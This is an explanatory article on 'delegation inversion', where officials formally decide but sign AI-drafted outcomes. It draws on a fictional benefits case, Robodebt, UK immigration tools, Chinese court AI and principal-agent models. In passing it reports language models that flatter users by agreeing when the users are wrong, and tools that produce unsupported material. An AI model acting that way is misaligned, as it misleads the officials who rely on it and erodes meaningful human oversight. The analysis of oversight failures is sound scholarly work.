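# Delegation inversion in government: when AI systems decide and officials sign

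## What delegation inversion is and how it differs from advice and automation

Delegation inversion is a pattern in public administration in which an official keeps the legal power to decide a case, but a computer system determines the decision and what the official must do to complete it. The official is nominally using a tool but in practice receives a finished file and signs it. The term is not established, and researchers use several others. Much of what they know comes from older scoring tools rather than language models, so "system" here means any algorithm, score, model or AI agent that an agency uses in an official decision.

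### Principals, agents and two kinds of authority

To delegate is to give someone a task and enough authority to carry it out. Economists call the person who hands over the task the principal and the person who takes it on the agent, and *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) applies these terms to AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation is more than dividing up a job, because responsibility moves with the work and someone has to answer for the outcome. Under the common law of agency, the agent also acts subject to the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the condition for that control, which is that the principal must be able to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the arrangement throughout the relationship.

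An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take several steps towards a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes such software as able to carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. The term "agent" has a different meaning in economics, and whether an AI agent is also an agent in that sense depends on who controls whom.

Ana Ruiz, a caseworker in a fictional benefits office, has the statutory power to continue, reduce or stop a claimant's housing benefit. This recognised right to decide is her formal authority. Real authority is effective control over the decision. The same person usually has both, but Ruiz has only formal authority when she signs decisions whose contents she has no practical way of shaping. Economists have a formal model of why this happens, based on who holds the information.

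Ruiz did not choose the software on her desk. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to public administration and places the delegating principal higher up, among the policymakers and senior administrators who decide whether and how to bring a system in. These ministers and managers, together with the designers and vendors, are the rule-makers. They set the system's rules and thresholds and determine which overrides it permits, where an override is an official's decision that departs from the system's output. The rule-makers have delegated work to the system and the agency has delegated decisions to Ruiz, and any trouble starts where these two delegations meet.

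### One claim, handled four ways

Daniel Marsh receives housing benefit, which falls by a pound for every pound of income he has. For three months, his sister pays £300 a month into his bank account to repay a loan. He has not declared the money, but loan repayments do not count as income. A letter from her has been in his file since the spring.

In an office without software, Ruiz notices the deposits during a yearly review and wonders what they are. She searches the file, finds the letter, calls Marsh to check, and writes a decision that leaves his benefit unchanged. She holds both formal and real authority over the decision.

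If the office adds a scoring tool, Ruiz's screen shows a 72 per cent risk of undeclared income when she opens the file. The tool is giving advice, because she still reads the file, finds the letter and writes the same decision. Advice can go wrong, most obviously through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking even when other evidence points the other way. A caseworker who always follows the score has given away her real authority even though the software hasn't changed, but nothing in this arrangement pushes her to do so.

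Suppose instead that the system drafts the decision and Ruiz approves it. The software matches bank data against declared income, treats the three deposits as earnings and drafts a decision to reduce the benefit by £300 a month and recover £900. The draft arrives in her queue with a one-page summary and an approve button. The software did not process the sister's scanned letter, so the summary omits it. To reject the draft, Ruiz must give written reasons and get her supervisor's agreement, and she has forty drafts to clear by five o'clock. She approves it, and her managers can truthfully report that there is a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect.

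In the last version, an AI agent runs the case. It opens the file without Ruiz and sends her a list of tasks: upload the March bank statement, confirm the rent, and sign. She does them between other jobs and never sees the whole case, but the letter to Marsh goes out under her name.

In the drafting version, delegation inverts once the software has produced the decision and Ruiz can sign it with far less effort than she would need to check it. Her formal authority is unchanged, but the outcome for Marsh now depends on which documents the software processed. With the AI agent, the inversion extends to Ruiz's working day, because the software assigns the tasks and she carries them out. Ride-hailing and logistics firms already use similar software to allocate tasks, which Tomašev and colleagues count as delegation from AI to people.

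Neither a draft nor a request from the software produces inversion by itself. If Ruiz had an hour for each file and could reject a draft with one click, the same text would be a convenience. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that the direction of delegation "reverses repeatedly" in ordinary use, as when an AI agent needs missing information, an approval or a password from a person. It classes this as escalation rather than as full delegation of a job to a human. That seems right for many cases, since an assistant who asks the boss for a document still works for the boss. But it matters for Marsh that the request reaches Ruiz after the software has fixed both the question and the answer.

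The amount of work the software does is also a poor guide. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should execute, how much it should lead, and where authority over consequential decisions should stay. A tool that searches ten thousand pages to answer Ruiz's own question may do far more work than one that fills in a single figure she cannot change.

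Similar arrangements exist in workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared workers' accounts of AI in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare the systems assisted staff, while in finance the system had authority over the consequential decision and staff had to explain that decision to customers. One management participant described the system's recommendation as "the starting point" for the work. The study had only five management cases, so it can show that such arrangements exist but hardly how common they are.

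### Four questions that identify inversion

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) is the closest published account of delegation inversion, and it takes its model from imperial China. Secretaries at the Ming court attached a slip with a proposed reply to each memorial sent to the emperor. Only the emperor could approve the slip, in red ink, or write a different reply, but there were so many memorials that the draft in effect became the decision. Niu argues that AI similarly moves control to whatever layer routes the evidence and writes the defaults, while the sign-off stays where it was. The argument rests on history and theory. The paper's statistical test concerns how often AI failures become public in different countries, so it cannot show whether any official has lost control of a file. An auditor could still use the argument to develop questions for a real office.

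One difference is who frames the question. Ruiz wanted to know what the deposits were. The draft starts instead from how much undeclared income Marsh had, and "none" is an odd answer to enter on a form built around that question.

Retrieval software selects the evidence an official sees by passing on only the top-ranked documents. Niu compares it with Tang court officials who could hold back a report until it no longer mattered. Ruiz has no reason to look for a letter that her summary does not mention.

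It matters who writes the default answer, the one that goes through unless somebody objects, and what consequences the official faces for refusing it. For Ruiz, refusing takes time, requires written reasons and tries her supervisor's patience. Niu adds the risk of blame, because an official who overrides the system and gets it wrong answers for that alone, while one who followed the system can point to its reliability.

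| | Ruiz decides alone | System advises | System drafts, Ruiz approves | AI agent assigns tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | Ruiz | Mostly Ruiz | System | System |
| Who selects the evidence | Ruiz | Ruiz, with a score added | System | System; Ruiz fetches items on request |
| Who writes the default answer | Nobody | Nobody | System | System |
| What refusal costs Ruiz | Nothing to refuse | Nothing; she ignores the score | Time, written reasons, a supervisor's agreement | The same, plus a stalled case |

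One has to consider the answers together, because Ruiz gains little from being able to refuse easily if she never learns of the letter, or from having a complete file if she has only ninety seconds to read it.

A high rate of agreement proves nothing either way, because the drafts may be good. The override rate, the share of all cases in which officials override the system, therefore needs to be read alongside the error-catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that officials correct. Suppose four drafts in a hundred are wrong and Ruiz overrides two. Her override rate is 2 per cent whichever two she overrides, but she has caught half the errors if both drafts were wrong and none if both were sound.

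### Full automation: Robodebt

Under full automation, no official decides the individual case, so there is no signature that might lack a real decision behind it. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example. Centrelink, the country's welfare payments service, had long compared the incomes people declared with tax records. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the older process. A compliance officer took part in every investigation. The officer asked for payslips, then generally wrote to the employer, and could spread annual earnings over the period in question only after every other route had failed. The department handled about 20,000 cases a year this way.

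In July 2016, the department launched the Online Compliance Intervention, which generated about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to find and enter their old pay data themselves. If they did not, the software calculated the debt from averaged tax data.

Averaging fails whenever income is uneven, because Australian entitlements are calculated fortnightly. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of thirteen fortnights and nothing in the other thirteen, when she claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Meers and colleagues accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department held. But in November 2019 the government agreed to Federal Court orders that the method was unlawful, and in 2020, according to the summary of the inquiry's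 report, it reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review and releasing business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the Online Compliance Intervention. Robodebt was therefore not delegation inversion, at least in that phase, because the software's requests went to citizens and the process included no official who could have refused anything.

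Requiring human approval can itself lead to inversion. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* cites a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who noted that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and summed up the Robodebt report's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Suppose the department had done this as cheaply as possible, by having its existing compliance officers approve each debt. It expected to undertake around 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, some 39 times the old caseload, so the officers would have had about a fortieth of the time for each file and been in the same position as Ruiz.

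People had also written Robodebt's rules. The commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the automation extremely rigid and observed that the coded rules would stay in place until somebody changed them. Tech Policy Press' *Where is accountability when governments deploy AI* similarly argues that the priorities of newer systems are set when the systems are designed and authorised, well before a resident has cause to complain.

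### Relying on an expert

Officials have always signed other people's conclusions. If Marsh claimed a disability benefit, Ruiz, the caseworker, would rely on a doctor's report, and nobody would think the doctor had taken over her job. Ruiz chooses what to ask, the report covers one part of the decision, and she can call the doctor or get a second opinion. Tomašev and colleagues use "trust calibration" for the requirement that trust in whoever does a task should match what that party can actually do. A caseworker who knows a doctor's record and relies on the doctor's reports accordingly is doing her job well.

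The agency-law condition adds a test of control, which calibration leaves out. Ruiz sees no record of the drafting system's errors, cannot change its instructions and cannot stop using it. Her managers may also find it hard to stop. Wuttke and colleagues warn that agencies which let human expertise go can lose the ability to reverse the delegation. On this test, even reliance on a very accurate system can be inversion, because accuracy bears on whether an arrangement is a good one but does not settle who decides. The test also covers reliance on some human experts, since a caseworker who must accept a medical assessor's score without question has no more control than one who must accept a computer's.

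### Other names for the pattern

*New development* (2026), an article on AI agents in public governance, uses the broader term "delegation drift" for relationships between officials and AI agents, senior and junior officials, and governments and the firms that build their software. Niu's term, "chancellorization", fits the signing official closely but carries a larger claim about the hollowing out of sovereignty. The closest idea to "inversion" is the "competence-control dilemma", which Wuttke and colleagues take from Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl (2020). It holds that when agents know far more than their principals, the gap can "invert power relationships".

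Other terms each describe part of the pattern. Automation bias is the psychological term for a person's habit of over-relying on automated systems, however the office is designed. The "moral crumple zone", which Niu credits to Elish (2019), describes a human operator who takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Rubber-stamping is the everyday word. Lawyers use tests of whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.

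People who look at an office like Ruiz's disagree about who decides there and about who should, and their views fall into four positions:

- The system decides, because software that frames the question, selects the evidence and produces the answer has settled the case before Ruiz signs.
- Officials still decide, because they know things that the file does not contain and can depart from a draft when they see reason to.
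- The rule-makers decide, because the software applies rules, thresholds and limits on overrides that ministers, managers, designers and vendors have set.
- The system should decide openly, because where software settles cases well, a formal signature only hides that fact from the people whom the decisions affect.

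## Why authority can pass to whoever holds the information

The claim that a system can take over an official's decisions grew out of an older observation about officials. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought this held for parliaments and elected presidents as much as for kings. A minister can overrule the officials, but they know what is in the files and, Weber added, tend to keep it to themselves. When a system has processed Daniel Marsh's file and Ana Ruiz has not, she is in the minister's position, with the authority to overrule the system but without knowing what is in the file.

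### A model of rubber-stamping

Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned Weber's point into a mathematical model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent investigates them for her. Neither knows at first which projects are good and which would do serious damage. The principal can put effort into finding out, and she learns everything with probability E and nothing otherwise. The agent learns everything with probability e.

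If the principal learns the facts, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, he recommends the project he likes best and she approves it. If neither does, no project goes ahead. The agent's recommendation therefore determines which project is chosen with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal learns the facts and e is the probability that the agent does.

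An uninformed principal who chooses a project herself could pick a disastrous one, while the agent's favourite is usually decent for her too. Aghion and Tirole write α for the fraction of her best possible payoff that she can expect when the agent gets his way. As long as α is above zero, she does better on average by approving his choice than by refusing it.

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from any real office.

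| | Attentive principal, patchy agent | Overloaded principal, capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal learns the facts (E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the agent learns the facts (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Cases the principal settles | 60% | 10% |
| Cases the agent settles | 20% | 85.5% |
| Cases where nothing goes ahead | 20% | 4.5% |

The principal's formal authority is the same in both columns, and she could overrule the agent in every case.

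A low E can be a reasonable response to a well-informed agent rather than a sign of laziness. Learning the facts gains her (1 − αe)B, where B is her payoff from the best project, and she investigates until a little more effort would no longer be worth the trouble. If B is 100 and α is 0.8, learning the facts herself is worth 60 to her when the agent knows them half the time, but only 24 when the agent knows them 95 per cent of the time. A caseworker who opens fewer files after the software improves is responding to the same fall in the value of checking.

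The principal may not be worse off. With these values, her expected payoff before subtracting her effort rises from 76 in the first column to 78.4 in the second, even though she now decides only one case in ten. But if α is 0.5, her payoff falls from 70 to about 53. Whether the shift does harm depends on how closely the agent's choices match the ones she would make, and a principal who has stopped checking will find it hard to notice if the match gets worse.

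Aghion and Tirole list several factors that give an agent more real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent deadlines and having several superiors who must agree before anyone intervenes. They also note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it, because by then they have no time to investigate. An official who first sees a case as a finished draft is in much the same position.

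Aghion and Tirole describe an exception in a footnote. In their model, the principal's formal authority becomes worthless only because she would rather have any plausible proposal than none. If one of the possible proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, and she can verify evidence about it without effort or expense, she can refuse to sign until the agent has ruled that proposal out. Ruiz could likewise refuse to cut Marsh's benefit until the draft came with proof that the deposits were income. Her power to refuse would be worth something even if she knew little about the case, provided that leaving the benefit alone was acceptable and refusing did her little harm.

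### What changes when the agent is software

Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind. Their agent gets a private benefit from his favourite project, such as an easier job or a better career, and finds investigation tiring. He works harder when he expects to get his way, so a principal who interferes less gets more initiative. This is one of the main reasons to delegate in their model.

Software has no career and does not tire. Its e depends on its design and data, so Ruiz could open every file in her queue without lowering it. An agency therefore cannot justify light checking as a way to keep the system motivated. But the other half of the model still applies, because the official must decide how much effort to spend on checking, and a more capable system makes that effort less worthwhile.

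AI systems also differ from human subordinates in why they leave information out. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's may keep information from her because she is more likely to overrule him if she is well informed. Software of this kind has no stake in getting its way. When Marsh's summary omits his sister's letter, the cause is how someone built the system, which can be changed. In that respect, the information gap between an official and a system should be easier to close than the one between Weber's minister and his civil servants.

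Another assumption fails in the opposite direction. Aghion and Tirole's agent admits when he has learned nothing, since a blind recommendation could hurt him as well, so a proposal is a sign that he knows the facts. A drafting system can produce a draft without the relevant evidence, as it did for Marsh. If it always produces one and the official signs whenever she is uninformed, the system settles 90 per cent of cases in the second column of the table instead of 85.5. The drafts in the extra 4.5 per cent of cases are guesses that look just like the other drafts. In the first column, the system's share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, and half of those drafts are guesses.

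It is realistic to worry that some of a language model's drafts are guesses. Niu cites a 2024 test of leading legal research tools that retrieve documents to ground their answers. The test found made-up or unsupported material at rates of roughly 17 to 33 per cent. Current products may do better, but an official still needs a way to tell which drafts are guesses.

If software has no interests of its own, α has to fall below 1 for some other reason. Wuttke and colleagues point to skewed training data, badly specified models and vague objectives. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, adds the preferences of the firm that trained the model. He calls it "stacked delegation" when an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. He ran 20 two-option scenarios on commercial models from OpenAI and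 Anthropic, and on Meta's Llama before and after training to align it with Meta's chosen values. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The scenarios concerned business decisions, so they show only that a vendor's preferences can persist despite a customer's instructions, not how often this affects government decisions.

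Ruiz also doesn't fit the role of principal well. Aghion and Tirole's principal offers the contract and collects the payoff, and Ruiz does neither. She does the work of checking but gets little of the benefit, so she might well check less than the model predicts. Professional pride or fear of an appeal could lead her to check more.

### Competence and control

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can always decide to investigate more. The competence-control theory of Abbott and colleagues deals with principals who no longer can. It concerns governors, such as states, that work through intermediaries. A governor wants a competent intermediary, but competence makes the intermediary hard to replace and gives it leverage. Tight control restricts what the intermediary can do, which puts the policy at risk. The governor therefore has to trade off competence against control.

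Wuttke and colleagues derive three problems for government AI from this theory. Assessability concerns whether the principal can work out how the system reaches its decisions. Dependency concerns whether the agency could still take the work back. Contestability concerns whether anyone can challenge a decision and get it corrected.

All three affect E. Poor assessability makes checking harder, so officials do less of it. Dependency lowers E for years, because lost expertise is slow to rebuild. Contestability mainly protects people like Marsh, but it also helps the official, who may learn that a draft was wrong only through a successful appeal. Wuttke and colleagues call the likely path "failure by success", in which early gains in speed and cost encourage wider use and the loss of control becomes apparent later.

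They tested how the public reacts to this prospect in a survey experiment, registering its design and hypotheses in advance. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online survey panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, in one of five randomly assigned versions. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did it and brought benefits such as faster payments. The other three described the same benefits and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

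After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of lost control from 1 to 7. Compared with the human version, the benefits-only version raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71 and raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14. When the description included one of the risks, trust fell to about half a point below the human version and the sense of lost control rose to around 5.4. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

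The split result for the benefits-only version is the most interesting, since the text mentioned no problem with control. But the comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the human versions emphasize delays, mistakes and inconsistency while the benefits-only versions are entirely positive, which would tend to inflate the gain in trust. The risk versions are slanted the opposite way, and one ends by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

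The results for welfare, the field closest to Ruiz's, are also weaker than the averages. Wuttke and colleagues describe the effects as robust across all three policy areas, but when they analysed the welfare descriptions separately, the falls in trust after the dependency and contestability paragraphs were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The rise in the sense of lost control after the benefits-only version also fell just short of significance. The risk paragraphs did sharply increase the sense of lost control in all three areas.

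The survey experiment asked members of the public about imaginary offices and observed nobody handling a case, so it cannot show whether delegation inversion happens. In the contestability text for tax, for example, participants read that staff cuts had turned the human auditor into "a mere rubber stamp", and then reported how they felt about it. The results do show that many people would mind delegation inversion if they heard about it.

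### Three Chinese courts

Niu looks to imperial China for the missing cases. He bases his "Chancellor Trap" on three episodes, each showing a different way a ruler can lose control while keeping the right to decide.

One example comes from the Qin court in the third century BCE. Zhao Gao, the chancellor, wanted to revolt but did not know whether the other officials would go along. He brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted. The officials could all see what the animal was, but they learned that they could be punished for saying so, and the emperor could no longer rely on what they reported.

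Niu compares this with language models that learn from human ratings and come to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. The comparison is loose, because the Qin officials deferred to the chancellor, whereas a flattering model agrees with the person it is supposed to inform. A closer modern equivalent would be a caseworker who has seen a colleague reprimanded for overriding the system and signs the next draft knowing it is wrong. Aghion and Tirole's formula does not cover her, because she has the facts, so E is 1, yet the system's draft still prevails.

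After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to get military orders out quickly, and the regular bureaucracy was slow, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. Niu gives the example of a famine report that arrives after the emperor has approved a military campaign. Nobody has to forge anything, and the emperor has no reason to think he is missing a document.

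In the Ming case, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380 so that all executive power would rest with the throne. No single person could get through the resulting paperwork, so the court came to depend on the secretaries and their draft replies. This is an extreme form of Aghion and Tirole's overload. The emperor had increased his formal authority but reduced the throne's real authority by taking on more decisions than anyone could examine. A modern rule that one official must personally approve every decision carries the same risk.

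These episodes make the mechanisms easy to understand, but they are weak evidence of how often rulers lose control in this way. Niu chose them because they show each mechanism separately, and he does not compare them with courts where the ruler stayed in charge. He also quotes from histories compiled under later dynasties, by scholars who may have had reasons to portray earlier rulers as having lost control. There are also counterexamples, in which rulers set up a second channel of information so that they did not have to rely on the first. Under the Qing, which followed the Ming, the Kangxi and Yongzheng emperors had certain officials send them sealed reports that bypassed the secretariat, and they wrote the replies themselves.

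### What the regression measures

Niu also runs a statistical test on ten unnamed advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. The main analysis has 80 observations, each covering one country in one year. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, has any entry for that country in that year. The main predictor is the country's score one year earlier on a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. The analysis compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend across the years.

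The coefficient on the index is −1.004 (standard error 0.498), so a rise of 0.1 in a country's score is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. Because the estimate is based on only ten countries, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval, adjusted for the small sample, runs from roughly −2.1 to +0.1, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none.

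A second version of the test does pass the 5 per cent threshold, but it rests on six countries and 48 observations. The other four drop out because they had an incident in every year or in none. Another weakness is that the UN publishes the index every two years, so about half of the yearly scores cannot be fresh measurements.

Niu also finds no clear relationship between the index and incidents per capita. He reads this as consistent with digital administration hiding failures without making them smaller. But that estimate is imprecise too, and finding no effect in such a small sample is weak evidence that none exists.

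The main problem is that neither variable measures who decides, and more countries and better data would not solve it. A government can score well on the index by putting its tax forms online, even if it uses no AI in its decisions. The database covers failures by private companies as well as public agencies, and it includes only incidents that someone has reported publicly. A country could have few recorded incidents in a year because its systems worked well, because its agencies handled complaints internally or because journalists were covering other stories. Niu accepts that we cannot tell from the record whether government is safer or its failures are less visible.

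In these data, a captured official could look the same as an official with full control who made a mistake. Either could appear as an incident if someone found out, or not appear at all if nobody did. Niu names signs of capture that would be visible inside an office, such as a narrower set of options at the moment of decision and evidence that nobody can trace afterwards, but his regression includes neither.

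## How a review step becomes a signature

Niu argues that his framework is useful only if people can tie it to things an organisation can log, such as the evidence an official saw, the evidence the system omitted, the options on the screen and what happened when someone dissented. Daniel Marsh's file would leave traces of all of these before Ana Ruiz signed it. Seven mechanisms can act on the file during that process, and an office may have some without the others.

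### Which cases and documents reach the official

In the office without software, Ruiz came across the three deposits during a yearly review. Now the software chooses the file. A rule flags repeated payments that match no declared income, so Marsh goes near the top of Ruiz's queue, labelled "undeclared income". Another claimant's sister repays him in cash, which doesn't trigger the rule, so Ruiz may not open his file all year.

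The UK Home Office ranks immigration cases with a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, during a dispute over what it had to publish. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), IPIC uses "business rules" to include or exclude records under set conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and caseworkers receive recommendations in order of priority, so they don't have to search for the next suitable case.

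The Home Office says that IPIC recommends which case to work on next, never whether to grant or refuse an application. But its argument for keeping the rules secret suggests that the order matters a lot. It told the ICO that people who knew the rules could make sure their cases counted as "extremely low priority" and so avoid enforcement. That would work only if caseworkers seldom reached the cases at the bottom of the list.

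If ranking controls officials' attention, changing a ranking rule should change whom they investigate even when the law and the staff stay the same, and officials should rarely open a file from outside the list. If caseworkers often reorder the queue or add their own cases, the ranking has less influence than it seems. Ranking also cannot settle a case by itself, since Ruiz could clear Marsh in minutes if she had his sister's letter.

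She does not have the letter because the software did not retrieve it. Two Home Office tools could have the same effect in asylum cases. EIN, a UK immigration-law information service, reported on a legal opinion about them. One summarises applicants' interviews, and the other searches information about their countries of origin. A caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell which of the applicant's answers are missing. An omission there could do harm, though the existence of the tools does not show that any has.

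An auditor could look for omissions by comparing claimants who sent the same kind of evidence in different formats. Under the rules on Marsh's benefit, it doesn't matter whether his sister's letter is a scan or an email. If claimants with scanned letters lose more often, it is probably because officials never see the letters. Access logs would show whether officials open documents that the summary leaves out.

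A better test would be to give some officials the summary and others the complete file. If both groups reached the same decisions, the omissions would matter little. Officials also overlooked letters in paper files, so the omissions should be compared with how often that happened before the software was introduced.

### A finished answer

Ruiz opens the file and finds the draft that cuts Marsh's benefit. Niu argues that relying on such drafts becomes rational when approving one takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it.

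The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) describes experiments in some Chinese courts with systems that use preset templates to write whole judicial opinions, including the facts, the legal reasoning and the outcome. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views before the judgment became final.

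The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford reports that judgments at the Hainan High People's Court have taken half as long to produce since the court adopted an AI drafting system. Judges may be thinking about each case for as long as before and only spending less time typing, in which case nothing is lost. But they may instead be saving time by no longer working out the answer themselves, which would be a substantial loss, and the total hours would look the same.

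An agency could test how much the default matters by preparing two drafts for the same borderline case, one reducing the benefit and one leaving it alone, and assigning them to officials at random. If the decisions follow whichever draft the official received, the default is determining the outcome. Officials' edits are also informative, because someone who corrects the spelling in hundreds of drafts but never changes an amount is proofreading the drafts rather than reviewing the decisions.

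### What it costs to find an error

Ruiz has 40 files in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each. Suppose a full check takes 45 minutes, because she has to open every document and perhaps call the claimant. Suppose also that 4 per cent of the drafts are wrong and that a full check finds 80 per cent of the wrong ones. These numbers are illustrative.

Each check then has a 3.2 per cent chance of finding an error (0.04 × 0.8), so she needs about 31 checks to find one, which takes about 23 hours at 45 minutes each. Checking each day's 40 files would take 30 hours. If she only did full checks, she would finish 10 or 11 files a day and find an error roughly every third day, and the other files would go unread.

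The average time needed to find one error is t / (p × d), where t is the time each check takes, p is the share of drafts that are wrong and d is the share of wrong drafts that a check finds. In the table, d is 80 per cent throughout.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Hours per error found, 45-minute check | Hours per error found, 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 21 |
| 4% | 23 | 5.2 |
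| 10% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Ruiz could examine all 40 files in under seven hours if each check took ten minutes, but at 45 minutes each she cannot examine them all, whatever the error rate. If errors were as common as 20 per cent, though, she would at least find one or two a day, which might be enough to persuade her managers that something was wrong with the software.

When a system becomes more accurate, each check is less likely to find an error. If the error rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent, the number of wrong drafts falls from 1.6 a day to 0.4, which is good for claimants. But an official now needs nearly twelve working days to find one, and may well stop checking after a week without finding any. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal's effort also falls as the agent becomes better informed.

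A check can be worth its cost even when nobody has time to do it. If an hour of Ruiz's time costs the agency £25, finding one error costs about £590, which is less than the £900 Marsh stands to lose from the first three months alone. But the agency pays for the check, while Marsh bears the loss if it's skipped, and the agency's accounts would even show his £900 as money recovered.

Ruiz could also give every file a twelve-minute check. These checks would find more errors per hour than full ones if they caught more than about 21 per cent of the wrong drafts. That seems achievable for mistakes in arithmetic or dates. But Ruiz would be comparing the draft with the summary, which omits the letter, and so would miss Marsh's error every time.

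Concentrating on risky files works better if somebody can identify them. Suppose 10 of the 40 files contain three-quarters of the errors. The error rate among those ten is then 12 per cent, and finding an error takes under eight hours. Ruiz could check all ten fully in seven and a half hours and have a minute left for each of the other 30.

An explanation attached to the draft could also make checking easier, but only if using it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis that found this condition and also found that users need a reason to scrutinise the output. A note on Marsh's draft that the deposits "match no declared income" would be accurate but would save Ruiz no time. A link from each deposit to any letter from the person who paid it might reduce the check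 to a few minutes.

### Explaining an override

Suppose Ruiz does find the letter. She must still justify rejecting the draft, though she could approve it without giving any reason.

After a year of freedom of information requests, the campaign group Privacy International found a similar imbalance in IPIC. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that Home Office staff have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that, with demanding targets and a backlog of cases, little would stop officials from accepting recommendations simply because that is less work.

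The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, has not been trained on data and does no profiling. It said staff can reject a recommendation, and are encouraged to when the action is inappropriate. It sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, and it checks a random sample of the data or rules once a year. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because a caseworker still has to enter it in the main casework system.

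That last point weakens the argument from effort. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation writes an explanation and may then be finished, while one who accepts it has more work to do. Rejecting could therefore be quicker overall, depending on how long the explanation takes. The rest of the reply is compatible with Privacy International's account, since a department can encourage rejections and still make them more awkward than acceptances.

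The Information Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description in November 2024, after examining the material it had withheld. But he was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, which did not require him to watch caseworkers using the tool. The scope of IPIC is also disputed. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions and deportations, while the Commissioner did not agree with a complainant who argued that the training guide indicated a broader use than the Home Office had described.

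In August 2025, Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint about the lawfulness of IPIC and a second tool. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the second tool recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag or switch to a device they carry. Such a recommendation is much closer to Marsh's draft than a ranked list is, because it proposes an outcome for a particular person.

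The reported rules for Chinese judges are stricter than those for IPIC. According to the University of Cologne, some court platforms issue an alert when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide which earlier cases count as similar.

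Asking a judge to explain a departure from earlier cases is ordinary legal practice in many countries. Here, unusually, the explanation goes to the judge's superiors before the judgment is published, when they can still influence it and not just criticise it.

These alerts could affect many cases. Xu Jianfeng, the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, says the court's system connects to the desk of every working judge (quoted in Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*). But Xu was describing his own institution's project, and the connected courts may not all use deviation alerts.

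The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) set national policy for AI in China's courts. China Daily's *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* reports that they require judges to make all rulings and forbid AI to replace them. But the *Opinions* also allow courts to use AI results as a supplementary reference in "judicial supervision and management", which seems to leave room for alerts that tell a judge's superiors about an unusual draft.

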